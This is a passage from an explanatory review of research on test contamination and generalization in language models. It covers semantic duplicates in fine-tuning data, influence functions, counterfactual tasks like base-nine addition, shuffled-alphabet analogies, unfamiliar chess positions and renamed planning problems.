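A matching question can also come with a wrong solution. In one CodeForces problem, Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes, and Alice may only eat a cake tastier than any she has eaten before. Olmo's fine-tuning data contains a close restatement of this problem, with a program as the solution. Given a single cake, the program calculates that Alice eats none, but she would eat it. The share of questions with duplicates therefore measures how much of a test appeared in the training data. How much those duplicates raise the model's score has to be measured separately.

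### Training on half of a test

To measure the benefit, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of half the questions in a test. They then scored it on the original questions from both the "seen" and "unseen" halves, and on a control test from a related area. They call it shallow generalization if training raises the score on the unseen half but not on the control test.

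The researchers made the semantic duplicates themselves. For MuSR, they generated new stories from the same underlying clues, and in some versions changed details that do not affect who the culprit is. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the clues, shuffled them or replaced categories, such as colours with shapes. For MBPP, they had Claude Opus 4.5 write alternative solutions. The same model also wrote the step-by-step reasoning that Olmo learned from.

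The control for MuSR was TrueDetective, another set of detective stories. MBPP was paired with HumanEval, which also asks for short programs, and ZebraLogic with ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's ARC puzzles. All scores in the table are percentages.

| Test | Training items | Seen half | Unseen half | Control test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
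| MuSR | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | New stories, same clues | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Reworded clues | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic | All three changes at once | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
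| MBPP | Alternative solutions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR the model gained about 20 points on both halves. Training on a duplicate of a mystery helped no more with that mystery than with the others, so the model must have learned something about how to solve mysteries of this type. Some of that came from the teacher, Opus, which scores 91.6% on MuSR itself. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote the reasoning instead, Olmo's final scores were 4 to 5 points lower.

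It would help to train a model on entirely new mysteries of the same type, also with reasoning by Opus. If the gain were as large, it would come from practice at the test task, the effect that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied, and have little to do with duplication. Spiesberger and colleagues trained on the non-duplicate passages closest to the test questions, and MuSR scores barely changed. But Olmo's data contained nothing resembling a MuSR mystery, so those passages gave no practice at the task.

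The ZebraLogic results are harder to interpret because the model had already trained on about half the puzzles. Exact duplicates helped on both halves, semantic duplicates hardly helped, and the most heavily altered ones made the model worse. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that the combined changes made the puzzles and the teacher's reasoning too different from the test.

The contrast between remembering and learning is clearest on MBPP. Exact duplicates added 16.6 points on the seen half and 2.4 on the unseen half, while alternative solutions added 8.7 on the seen half and 7.2 on the unseen half. Each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so chance could account for much of the difference on the unseen half.

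The evidence that the gains generalize is stronger than the evidence that they are shallow. Olmo scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so a modest improvement could easily go undetected. ARC-Challenge covers a different subject from ZebraLogic, and semantic duplicates had produced no gain on ZebraLogic to carry over. HumanEval is the only control that closely resembles the benchmark it is paired with, MBPP, and leaves room for a visible improvement. Training on alternative solutions raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points, more than it raised the score on the unseen half of MBPP. In an earlier version of *soft contamination*, the team guessed that these solutions were varied enough to demand some generalization. The solutions also had a comment explaining almost every line, which may have taught the model more about programming than bare code would.

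### How many duplicates it takes

Training a model only on duplicates shows the most effect they can have. Spiesberger and colleagues also tried to reproduce a realistic proportion of duplicates. About 40% of the 0.1% of passages closest to a given MBPP question were duplicates of it, so they estimated that 4 in every 10,000 training items duplicate any one question (0.4 × 0.001). They then took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR questions.

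After ten passes through this mixture, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half of MuSR than versions trained on clean data. Olmo 3 scored 62.4% against 51.0%, Qwen3-8B 68.9% against 59.0%, and Qwen3.5-9B 74.7% against 63.3%. After five passes, Olmo 3's two versions had been indistinguishable on the unseen half, and part of the later difference arose because the clean version fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

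The rate of duplicates, 4 in 10,000 for each question, may not be realistic, however. MuSR has no natural duplicates in Olmo's data, so the rate comes from MBPP, whose simple tasks appear in many tutorials. Even for MBPP, it looks high. The test has 257 questions, so at that rate about a tenth of all the training data would be duplicates of them, unless many passages match several questions at once. An appendix reports tens to a hundred duplicates per question among roughly 350 million texts. If that counts all the duplicates, and not only those the judge checked, the true rate is more than a thousand times lower.

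The effect of a leaked test question also depends on when in training the model sees it. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters on data that included test questions. When the amount of training data was close to what a common rule recommends for a model's size, a small leak inflated the scores. With more than five times that amount, which many modern models have, the models could forget even questions they had seen 144 times. Models should forget less of what is duplicated in fine-tuning data, which comes near the end of training. Olmo's fine-tuning data contained many duplicates of test questions.

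A leak can also raise a model's score through memorization alone. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* describes small models (up to 344 million parameters) pretrained on web text mixed with copies of a mathematics test. Their scores rose because they had memorized the test, and they showed no sign of generalizing. Exact duplicates had a similar effect on Olmo in the realistic-dose experiment, where it gained 23 points on the seen questions and almost nothing on the unseen ones. But both Qwen models improved on unseen questions after training on exact duplicates, so larger or better-trained models may learn a method even from verbatim copies.

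When the training data is secret, researchers have to infer exposure from a model's behaviour. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) changed programming questions in ways a person would ignore and measured sensitivity as the largest drop in performance from one level of change to the next. They expected abrupt drops on memorized questions. StarCoder, whose training data includes the programming test APPS, had sensitivity scores of up to 0.8 on that test. Scores were low on CVEFixes and Defects4J, two tests that many researchers suspect have leaked, and Djiré and colleagues take this as a sign of generalization. But a model that had learned a method from a semantic duplicate would also perform well despite small changes in wording, so this approach cannot rule out the kind of contamination found in Olmo.

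### Comparing a model's output with its training text

Researchers can also start from a model's output and search its training data for the closest passage. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* for the 360-million and 1.7-billion-parameter versions of SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models. They indexed all the pretraining data, retrieved the 100 passages closest to each output and then used a second program to compare the texts in finer detail.

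A raw similarity score means little, because human writing also resembles other writing. Davydov and colleagues therefore divided each score by the typical score of human text that was not in the training data. A score of 1 means the output is as close to the training data as typical human writing is, and a lower score means it is more novel. SmolLM scored about 1 when it continued a human-written document, and SmolLM2 scored slightly higher. Both models' outputs were closer to their training data when they wrote without a prompt.

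They counted only correct answers on question-answering tests, because nonsense is always novel. Correct solutions to GSM8K's school arithmetic problems stayed close to the training data, while correct answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, were more novel. Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, gave more novel answers than the base models. The smaller SmolLM2 models also gave more novel answers than the larger ones.

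These results are weaker evidence about generality than they seem. The index covered only pretraining data, so an instruction-tuned model that imitated its fine-tuning examples would look original. The correctness check also missed errors. When the question was what happens if you swallow gum, the larger SmolLM2 base model's answer that it is not harmful scored 4.88, very close to its training text. The instruction-tuned version's answer, which warned of a blockage in the digestive system, scored 0.51. The test's reference answer is that the gum passes through, so the more novel answer was worse. A solution to a new arithmetic problem may also resemble no single training passage, even if it uses a textbook method that came entirely from the data.

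### Estimating which documents mattered

Finding a similar passage does not show that it affected the output. Removing the passage, training the model again and comparing the results would test this directly, but nobody could afford to do this for millions of passages one at a time. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. They calculate how a model's weights would shift if one training item counted slightly more, and how that shift would change a given output.

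For example, suppose a model has one weight, which is also its prediction, and trains on the numbers 2, 4 and 9 to minimize the average squared error. The best prediction is the mean, 5. Giving the 9 a small extra weight ε raises the prediction by about 4ε, because 9 is 4 above the mean. Each number has a weight of 1/3 in the average, so removing the 9 means setting ε to −1/3. The estimated prediction then falls by 4/3, to about 3.67. The true answer is 3, the mean of 2 and 4, so the estimated fall is too small. The estimate improves when each item is a smaller share of the data.

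For a language model, the influence of a document on an answer is:

influence = −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L

Here f is the log-probability of the answer and L is the model's penalty on the document. The symbol ∇ is how a quantity changes as each weight changes, and H describes how the total training penalty curves around the current weights. A positive result means the document made the answer more probable. Researchers approximate H because it is far too large to compute for billions of weights.

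Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million passages sampled from the pretraining data by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving simple equations. Each model got two of these three kinds, both of which it could do reliably.

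Ruis and colleagues found the answer among the 500 most influential passages for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, sometimes in Spanish or Portuguese. They found answers to the mathematical questions there only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one, even when they counted intermediate steps that appeared in separate passages.

A search of part of the sample found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in passages that had not ranked among the top 500. For slopes and equations, the search found answers to only three steps. The absence of answers from the top passages is therefore weaker evidence for those tasks, because the answers might have been missing from the sample altogether.

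The passages that influenced answers to the slope questions tended to show how to calculate a slope. A typical example is a JavaScript function that takes two points and computes (y2 − y1) ÷ (x2 − x1). Passages giving the procedure in code or mathematics ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A passage that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even when the questions used different numbers. Factual questions mostly showed no such pattern, and neither did control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning. Individual passages also had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones.

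Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were applying procedures learned from many documents, not retrieving answers. They acknowledge that the models may instead have relied on rare passages outside the sample, but they consider this unlikely for sums with small numbers. The relevance of the top passages supports that judgment. Their estimates leave out the fine-tuning data and the models' attention layers, which carry information from one part of a text to another. Worked solutions in the fine-tuning data could therefore have mattered a great deal without showing up in the estimates.

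### Whether a borrowed procedure counts

Under the definition that Spiesberger and colleagues use, the JavaScript function would be a semantic duplicate of every slope question, because anyone who has learned it can answer them all. Their study would therefore count it as contamination, while the other study counts it as evidence of a generalizable strategy. The findings are compatible. In both cases the method came from the training data, so the success is data-derived competence.

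Applying a method still takes some ability. To find a slope, the model has to recognize which procedure to use, put four numbers in the right places and do the arithmetic. Someone who accepts Kambhampati's account could reply that the model retrieves a template and fills in the blanks, but for slopes it is hard to say how that differs from knowing the formula.

Whether the borrowing matters depends on how people interpret the score. A programmer or model that has flattened many lists before deserves to pass a test of writing short programs. Competition problems, however, are meant to test whether the contestant can find the key idea. If the training data contained that idea in another problem, a correct solution is weaker evidence that the model could find the key idea in a new problem by itself. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that a model may still be useful if its training covers every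 common task.

How far that coverage extends depends on whether a procedure for one task helps with another. Ruis and colleagues mostly found no correlation between a passage's influence on one kind of mathematical question and its influence on another. For example, a passage that helped with slopes did not generally help with equations. However, they found that code was unusually influential for all the tasks they studied, and left open whether a model can learn something from code that applies to many tasks.

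## Changing the rules of a familiar task

A model that has learned to calculate slopes can answer new questions about slopes, but this does not show how widely its procedure applies. One way to find out is to change one of the task's rules, creating a counterfactual variant in which the usual answer is wrong but the same reasoning works. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) presents such variants for 11 tasks, including arithmetic, programming, logic, drawing and chess.

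### Addition in base nine

Every task has background conditions that people rarely state, such as the use of base ten in arithmetic. Wu and colleagues call the conditions behind most online examples of a task its "default world". In their prompts, they describe a different world and then ask the same kind of question.

In base ten, 27 + 62 is 89. Base nine has only the digits 0 to 8, so a column carries when its total reaches nine. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1. In the left-hand column, 2 + 6 plus the carried 1 also makes nine, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1 again, which gives 100. Converting to base ten confirms the answer. The base-nine number 27 is 2 × 9 + 7 = 25, and 62 is 6 × 9 + 2 = 56. Their sum is 81, or 9², which is written as 100 in base nine. A solver who forgets the new rule will answer 89, which is not a valid base-nine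 number because it contains the digit 9.

A wrong answer might only mean that the model did not understand the instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore also gave each model a "counterfactual comprehension check", an easier question under the same instruction. For arithmetic, they asked which whole number comes next. The number after 18 is 19 in base ten but 20 in base nine. GPT-4 passed this check 90% of the time in base nine. Claude 1.3 passed 47.5% of the time, so its score of about 1% on base-nine addition may partly reflect a failure to understand the rule.

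The table shows GPT-4's scores, in percent, on seven of the tasks when the prompt told it to think step by step.

| Task | Changed rule | Default | Changed | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base nine | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Working out what a Python program prints | List positions start at 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
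| Placing three objects on a map | Compass turned by 180 degrees | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100 |
| Naming a note in a famous tune | A different key | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One matching rule reversed | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

GPT-4 did worse under every changed rule in the table, but in most cases it did much better than chance. Chess was an exception, because half of the 400 openings were legal and a score of 53.6% is within the range of guessing. In base nine, a model that recited base-ten answers would have scored close to zero, so GPT-4 must have had more than memorized base-ten sums. But if it had a procedure for addition that worked in any base, it should have scored about 98% in base nine too. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting coexist in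 these models.

A model that succeeds at the changed task may still be relying on its training data. Wu and colleagues chose changes that already exist. For example, several programming languages count from 1, and some chess players swap the starting pieces. A model may therefore have learned a second, less practised procedure for base nine from textbooks instead of adapting the one for base ten. The test detects dependence on the most common version of a task, but a good score on the changed version does not prove that the model generalized beyond what it learned in training.

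### Difficulty, practice and time to think

The changed versions may also be harder. Numbers tend to be longer in base nine than in base ten. Musicians who need a note in an unusual key often recall the tune in its usual key and then shift it, which adds a step. Wu and colleagues had no human control group, but they expect that people would do worse under time pressure and would manage given enough time to reason and revise. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) found that people, too, reason more reliably when a problem's content supports the correct inference. GPT-4's drop of 16 points on premises that contradict common sense may therefore be no larger than a person's.

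But difficulty cannot explain all the drops. When GPT-4 answered without writing out steps, it scored 82.3% in base eight and only 23.4% in base nine. Base nine has equally simple rules and is closer to base ten, but base eight is probably more common in online text because programmers use it. The compass task gives clearer evidence. With the compass turned by 180 degrees, GPT-4 scored 9%, while PaLM-2, a weaker Google model, scored 91%, higher than its 84% on the normal version. Both models passed every comprehension check, so GPT-4 must have had a problem with the turned compass that PaLM-2 did not. The scoring exaggerates the difference, because an answer counted only if all three objects were in the right place. GPT-4 placed 36% of the individual objects correctly, against 96% for PaLM-2.

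Wu and colleagues also point out that GPT-4's accuracy fell more slowly in base ten than in other bases as the numbers got longer, which they take as a sign of memorization. From two digits to four, its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base ten and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base nine. However, errors accumulate over longer sums. If a four-digit sum is like two two-digit sums in a row, a model that gets 38.6% of the short ones right should get 14.9% of the long ones right (0.386²), close to the 14.6% observed. The same calculation predicts 55% in base sixteen, but GPT-4 scored only 9.1%, so accumulated errors alone don't explain the drop there.

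Step-by-step reasoning narrowed some of the gaps. It raised GPT-4's score on the altered SET game from 21% to 61%, and its score in base nine from 23.4% to 38.6%. But it lowered the score in base eight from 82.3% to 60.2%, perhaps because GPT-4 had memorized some of the answers and made mistakes when deriving them.

Worked examples helped more. With 16 of them in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 88.4% in base nine and 99.9% in base eight, so the gap between base ten and base nine shrank from about 60 points to 11.5. The gains were levelling off by then, and Wu and colleagues doubt that more examples would close the gap. Still, a model that improves this much from 16 examples is not confined to base ten. The improvement is evidence of in-context learning, but because the examples showed the method, it doesn't show that GPT-4 could have worked out the method from the rule alone.

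These scores come from models released in 2023, before companies sold reasoning models. In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested some later models on a related task. They argue that problems like those of Wu and colleagues are too easy in one respect, because the prompt states everything the solver needs. In their own problems, a program uses a hidden number r. One program returns x + r if x is above 15 and r is below 5, r × x if x is above 15 and r is at least 5, and r − x otherwise. Suppose r is a whole number from 2 to 8 and the program returned 21 when x was 17. Then r must be 4, because multiplying would have given at least 85. If x had been 10 instead, the program would have returned 4 − 10, or −6.

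OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did well when the prompt gave the value of r, but their accuracy fell by 25% to 40% when they had to infer it. This suggests that reasoning models can follow a stated change of inputs and have more trouble working backwards from a result. However, the programs were in ordinary Python, so the experiment doesn't show how much of GPT-4's gap in base nine would remain in a reasoning model.

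### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

Psychologists have had a similar dispute over a letter puzzle. If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave GPT-3 several kinds of analogy problem, including puzzles like this one, and found that it matched or beat people in most settings. They concluded that it had acquired the ability to solve new analogy problems without training on them.

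The ordinary alphabet appears in order in many documents, so GPT-3's training data may have helped it solve alphabet puzzles. In their *Response* (2023), Hodel and West shuffled the alphabet and made some letters move two places instead of one, and GPT-3 did poorly. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters and printed the new alphabet above each puzzle. In one version, b and u trade places, so the alphabet begins a u c d e. They also made two alphabets out of non-letter symbols.

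Lewis and Mitchell gave the same puzzles to people, which provided the control that the base-nine test lacked. Across all the alphabets, people solved 75.3% of the puzzles, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. People did about equally well however many letters had moved, but the models did worse with shuffled alphabets and worse still with symbols. Of the people's wrong answers, 39% followed a different but defensible rule, such as replacing the last letter with "e", compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's.

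Lewis and Mitchell found less one-sided results when they extended the comparison in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). On letter puzzles that required more complex analogies, people also did badly, and the contrast with the models shrank. In puzzles where the solver fills a blank in a grid of digits, moving the blank away from its usual corner hurt the models but not the people. Replacing the digits with other symbols made little difference to either. A trivial change of layout can therefore cause a failure even when unfamiliar symbols do not.

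Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled alphabet tests whether the solver can count positions in an unfamiliar list as well as find the rule. Language models were known to do such counting badly. GPT-4 alone solved 21.7% of their puzzles, and thinking step by step helped somewhat. When GPT-4 could write and run code, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of people. The same system scored 22.5% when instructed not to run code, so the improvement must have come from running code.

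In one example from the 2024 preprint of the reply, the alphabet starts x y l k w b f z t, and q a h v becomes q a h m. GPT-4 wrote a short program to look up the letters' positions and found that the last letter had moved from position 15 to position 17. It then moved the last letter of k w b f two positions and correctly answered k w b t. The prompt had not mentioned code or positions. To check whether GPT-4 had seen the published puzzles in training, Webb and colleagues wrote new ones with another alphabet, and GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed.

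Human-level accuracy is a modest standard here. According to the preprint's error tables, GPT-4 with code got 20 of 60 puzzles wrong when letters moved one place and 30 of 60 wrong when they moved two. It failed all 20 puzzles about repairing an out-of-order sequence, though 16 of those answers followed another valid rule. It also failed nine of the ten puzzles about extending a sequence by a two-place step, because it didn't use code to measure the step and assumed it was one. These nine errors support the explanation that counting was the problem.

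Lewis and Mitchell's comprehension check is harder to fit into that explanation. GPT-4 could name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet at least 99% of the time, so it could take a single step forward. It may have been worse at recognizing a step already taken. When Webb and colleagues asked it how far apart two letters were, with true answers between −2 and 2, it was right only 10.8% of the time. Guessing among five answers would give about 20%, which suggests that its errors were not random. GPT-4 may have been measuring distances in the ordinary alphabet. If so, the memorized order interfered with the new one, as the critics had suspected, and running code helped by bypassing it.

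Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the code turned an unfamiliar puzzle into a more familiar one about numbers, but reply that people also solve new problems by mapping them onto old ones. That is a fair description of reasoning by analogy, and GPT-4 chose the mapping without being told to. However, programmers learn very early how to look up an item's position in a list, so the training data would have contained many examples of that method. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could find the abstract rule in many of these puzzles once it had the positions. Lewis and Mitchell's results show that it could not do so reliably from the letters alone, although people could.

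### Chess positions far from known games

Researchers can also keep the rules fixed and make the material steadily less familiar. Pleiss and colleagues did this in the chess study that illustrated the problem of unequal difficulty. Their familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in master games, and the intermediate ones came from ten random moves by each side. The scattered ones had the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. Each model received a position as a line of text and had to suggest the best move.

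The table gives the share of legal moves and the average loss per move in hundredths of a pawn. Losses are capped at 1,000, and an illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000. The table uses the moves that the models wrote as a starting square and a target square.

| Model | Legal moves: familiar | Intermediate | Scattered | Average loss: familiar | Intermediate | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
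| GPT-3.5 | 37.2% | 17.6% | 4.2% | 648 | 893 | 989 |
| GPT-4o | 85.6% | 72.0% | 32.4% | 175 | 514 | 849 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 97.0% | 79.0% | 35.0% | 56 | 441 | 838 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 100% | 100% | 87.6% | 9 | 70 | 287 |

Every model's play got worse as the positions became less familiar. At the lowest reasoning setting of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, illegal moves rose from 0.2% in familiar positions to 8.2% in intermediate ones and 51.6% in scattered ones. Claude Opus 4.6's 72% rate of illegal moves in scattered positions probably overstates its weakness at chess, because in 200 of those 500 positions it started explaining its reasoning, against instructions, and reached the length limit for its answer. Without these cases, its rate was 54.3%.

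Pleiss and colleagues conclude that newer models are improving more and more slowly on unfamiliar positions. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average loss fell by about 70% in familiar positions but only about 6% in scattered ones. However, much of what OpenAI added between these two models was the ability to reason at length, which GPT-5 barely uses at the minimal setting. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's loss in scattered positions was about a third of GPT-4o's.

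Pleiss and colleagues also infer that reasoning mainly amplifies memorization, because it reduced GPT-5's loss less per token in scattered positions than in familiar ones. In familiar positions, GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens per move at the moderate setting and its loss fell by 77%, or about 22.5% per thousand tokens. In scattered positions it used about 17,000 tokens and its loss fell by 65%, or only 3.8% per thousand. This per-token measure is biased against hard problems, because a loss cannot fall by more than 100%. Even if GPT-5 had used those 17,000 tokens to play every scattered position perfectly, its loss would have fallen by only 5.9% per thousand.

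With minimal reasoning, even GPT-5's legal moves in scattered positions were no better than random legal moves. With moderate reasoning, its average loss on legal moves in these positions fell from 537 to 186. The training data cannot have contained these positions, though it certainly contained the general method of considering a move and looking for the opponent's best reply. GPT-5 could evidently apply that method to boards unlike any in a real game, but much less well than in familiar openings. Part of the remaining difference arises because scattered positions are harder.

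The evidence from illegal moves depends heavily on the rule that a player in check must deal with the attack on the king at once. The player to move was in check in 54% of the scattered positions but only 0.4% of the familiar ones. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 proposed illegal moves in 21.9% of the scattered positions where it was in check and in about 1% of the others. It therefore followed almost all of the rules, and mainly failed to notice or answer checks. Models that reasoned less made more illegal moves as positions became less familiar, even when the player was not in check. GPT-4o's rate in such cases rose from 32.7% in intermediate positions to 51.7% in scattered ones.

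Pleiss and colleagues had no human players to compare with the models. They cite an experiment in which people looked for checks on simplified boards, with letters in place of the usual chess symbols. The unfamiliar notation slowed the players down, but they made errors less than 1% of the time. However, those players could see a board, while the models had to work out where every piece stood from a line of text such as "8/2k5/3p4". People who had to choose a move from the same line of text, without drawing the board, would probably overlook some checks too.

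## Renaming the parts of a planning problem

In the chess study, the positions that looked least like known games were also harder to play, which made novelty and difficulty hard to separate. They are easier to separate in planning problems, because researchers can obfuscate a problem by replacing its names while keeping its logical structure. The problem then looks unfamiliar but has the same solutions.

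### One problem under two sets of names

Blocksworld is a standard problem in automated planning, the branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions to reach a goal. A hand rearranges blocks on a table. It can pick up a block from the table, put one down on the table, unstack a block from another, or stack it on another. The hand can hold only one block at a time. It can take a block, or stack another on it, only if that block is clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it.

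*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a collection of planning tests for language models, gives an example with four blocks. The red block is on the blue one, the yellow block is on the orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. Orange cannot move while yellow is on top of it, so the hand unstacks yellow and puts it down. It can then pick up orange and stack it on red, which is already clear.

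"Mystery Blocksworld" is the same problem with different words. A clear block has "province", a block on the table has "planet", an empty hand is "harmony" and holding a block is "pain". A block that rests on another "craves" it, and letters replace the colours. At the start, a craves b and d craves c, and the goal is for c to crave a.

| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Must be true before | Becomes true |
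|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack yellow from orange | Feast d from c | d craves c, province d, harmony | pain d, province c |
| Put down yellow | Succumb d | pain d | province d, planet d, harmony |
| Pick up orange | Attack c | province c, planet c, harmony | pain c |
| Stack orange on red | Overcome c from a | province a, pain c | c craves a, province c, harmony |

The prompt states all the rules, so a solver can find the plan without knowing that the problem is about blocks. Only "overcome" creates a craving, and that action needs pain c, which "attack" can supply. Attacking c needs province c, which the solver gets by feasting d from c. Feasting removes harmony, and succumbing d restores it.

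A classical planning program searches for a valid sequence in much this way. It uses names only to tell whether two mentions refer to the same thing, so renaming everything consistently makes no difference. Drew McDermott introduced obfuscated problems to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs did not depend on knowledge of particular problems (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, 2023). The planner Fast Downward solved all 600 Mystery problems in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024).

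This makes a planner the right control for the logic of the problem. Base-nine addition may take more work than base-ten addition, but renaming changes neither the length of the shortest plan nor the moves available at any point, so a solver that relied only on the stated rules would get the same score on both versions. However, a planner cannot measure how much harder the new names make a problem to read. That would take a human control group, and Valmeekam and colleagues tested people only on the ordinary version, where 39 out of 50 solved the one problem they received.

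### From near-collapse to a small gap

GPT-4 solved almost none of the problems with new names. With one solved example in the prompt, it solved 206 of 600 ordinary problems (34.3%), 26 Mystery problems (4.3%) and 12 problems with random letters and digits as names (2%). Without an example, it solved 210, 1 and 0, respectively. Valmeekam and colleagues also had a program point out the errors in failed plans, for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 then repaired 41 of 50 ordinary plans but only 5 of 50 Mystery plans.

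The researchers concluded that GPT-4's successes probably came from pattern matching, because a model that reasons should still solve the problems after the names change. The result fits the view that language models do approximate retrieval. But GPT-4 also failed about two thirds of the problems with ordinary names, which had only three to five blocks. It had no reliable method for Blocksworld under any names, so the experiment could not show whether a model with a reliable method would still be able to use it after the renaming.

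OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, came much closer to having a general planning ability. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), from the same group, reports that it solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of those in Mystery Blocksworld and 37.3% of those with new random strings. Its accuracy still fell by almost half on Mystery Blocksworld, but earlier models had solved none of the problems with these random strings.

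In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set much larger problems. They generated 360 new tasks of eight kinds, including lifts carrying passengers, rovers collecting samples, and Blocksworld with up to 477 blocks. For the obfuscated version, they replaced every name with a random string. Each model had one attempt per task and could not use tools. A program checked the plans. A later version of the paper adds newer models and stronger planners.

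| Solver | Ordinary tasks solved | Obfuscated tasks solved | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 | 0% |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Even when the parts of each task had meaningless names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than LAMA, an established planner that had 30 minutes per task, and nearly as many as the best planner in the comparison. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can plan only by following cues in familiar words.

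The small gaps are uncertain. With random names, Gemini 2.5 Pro's total fell by only 9, but it solved 7 more Blocksworld tasks, 9 more Spanner tasks and 14 fewer lift tasks. Across the eight kinds of task, its gains add up to 23 and its losses to 32. If chance alone had decided the direction of those changes, a net loss of 9 would not be surprising. Real effects that differ between kinds of task may also partly cancel out in the total.

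### What the familiar names contribute

Familiar names could help a model recognise a problem and recall a method for it. Blocksworld has appeared in planning research for decades, so the training data surely includes many solutions. Corrêa and colleagues found from Gemini's reasoning that it recognised four of the eight kinds of task despite the random names. A model that recognises Blocksworld from its rules can apply what it learned about the problem in training. Its success would then still come from its training data, though in a less superficial way than matching words.

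If familiar names only helped a model identify the problem, a few of them should be enough. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, tested this by replacing some or all of the names in the same 40 Blocksworld problems. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, solved 67.5% with the ordinary names, 62.5% with a quarter of them replaced, 47.5% with half, 37.5% with three quarters and 40% with all. Its accuracy fell while many familiar names remained, which suggests that names also help a model carry out a plan. But the difference between replacing no names and replacing all of them was only 11 problems, and some problems may have been trivial, since the goal was already met at the start in 15 of the 126 Blocksworld problems for which the team had found a shortest plan.

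Familiar names may also make it easier to track what is true after each action. Someone who reads that a hand has picked up a block knows that the hand is holding it, but has to look up what follows from "attack". Small losses of reliability matter in long plans because errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99.5% of the time will complete 61% of 100-step plans, but at 99% it will complete only 37%. Gemini 2.5 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on the obfuscated tasks it solved than on the ordinary ones, as one would expect if unfamiliar names made tracking harder.

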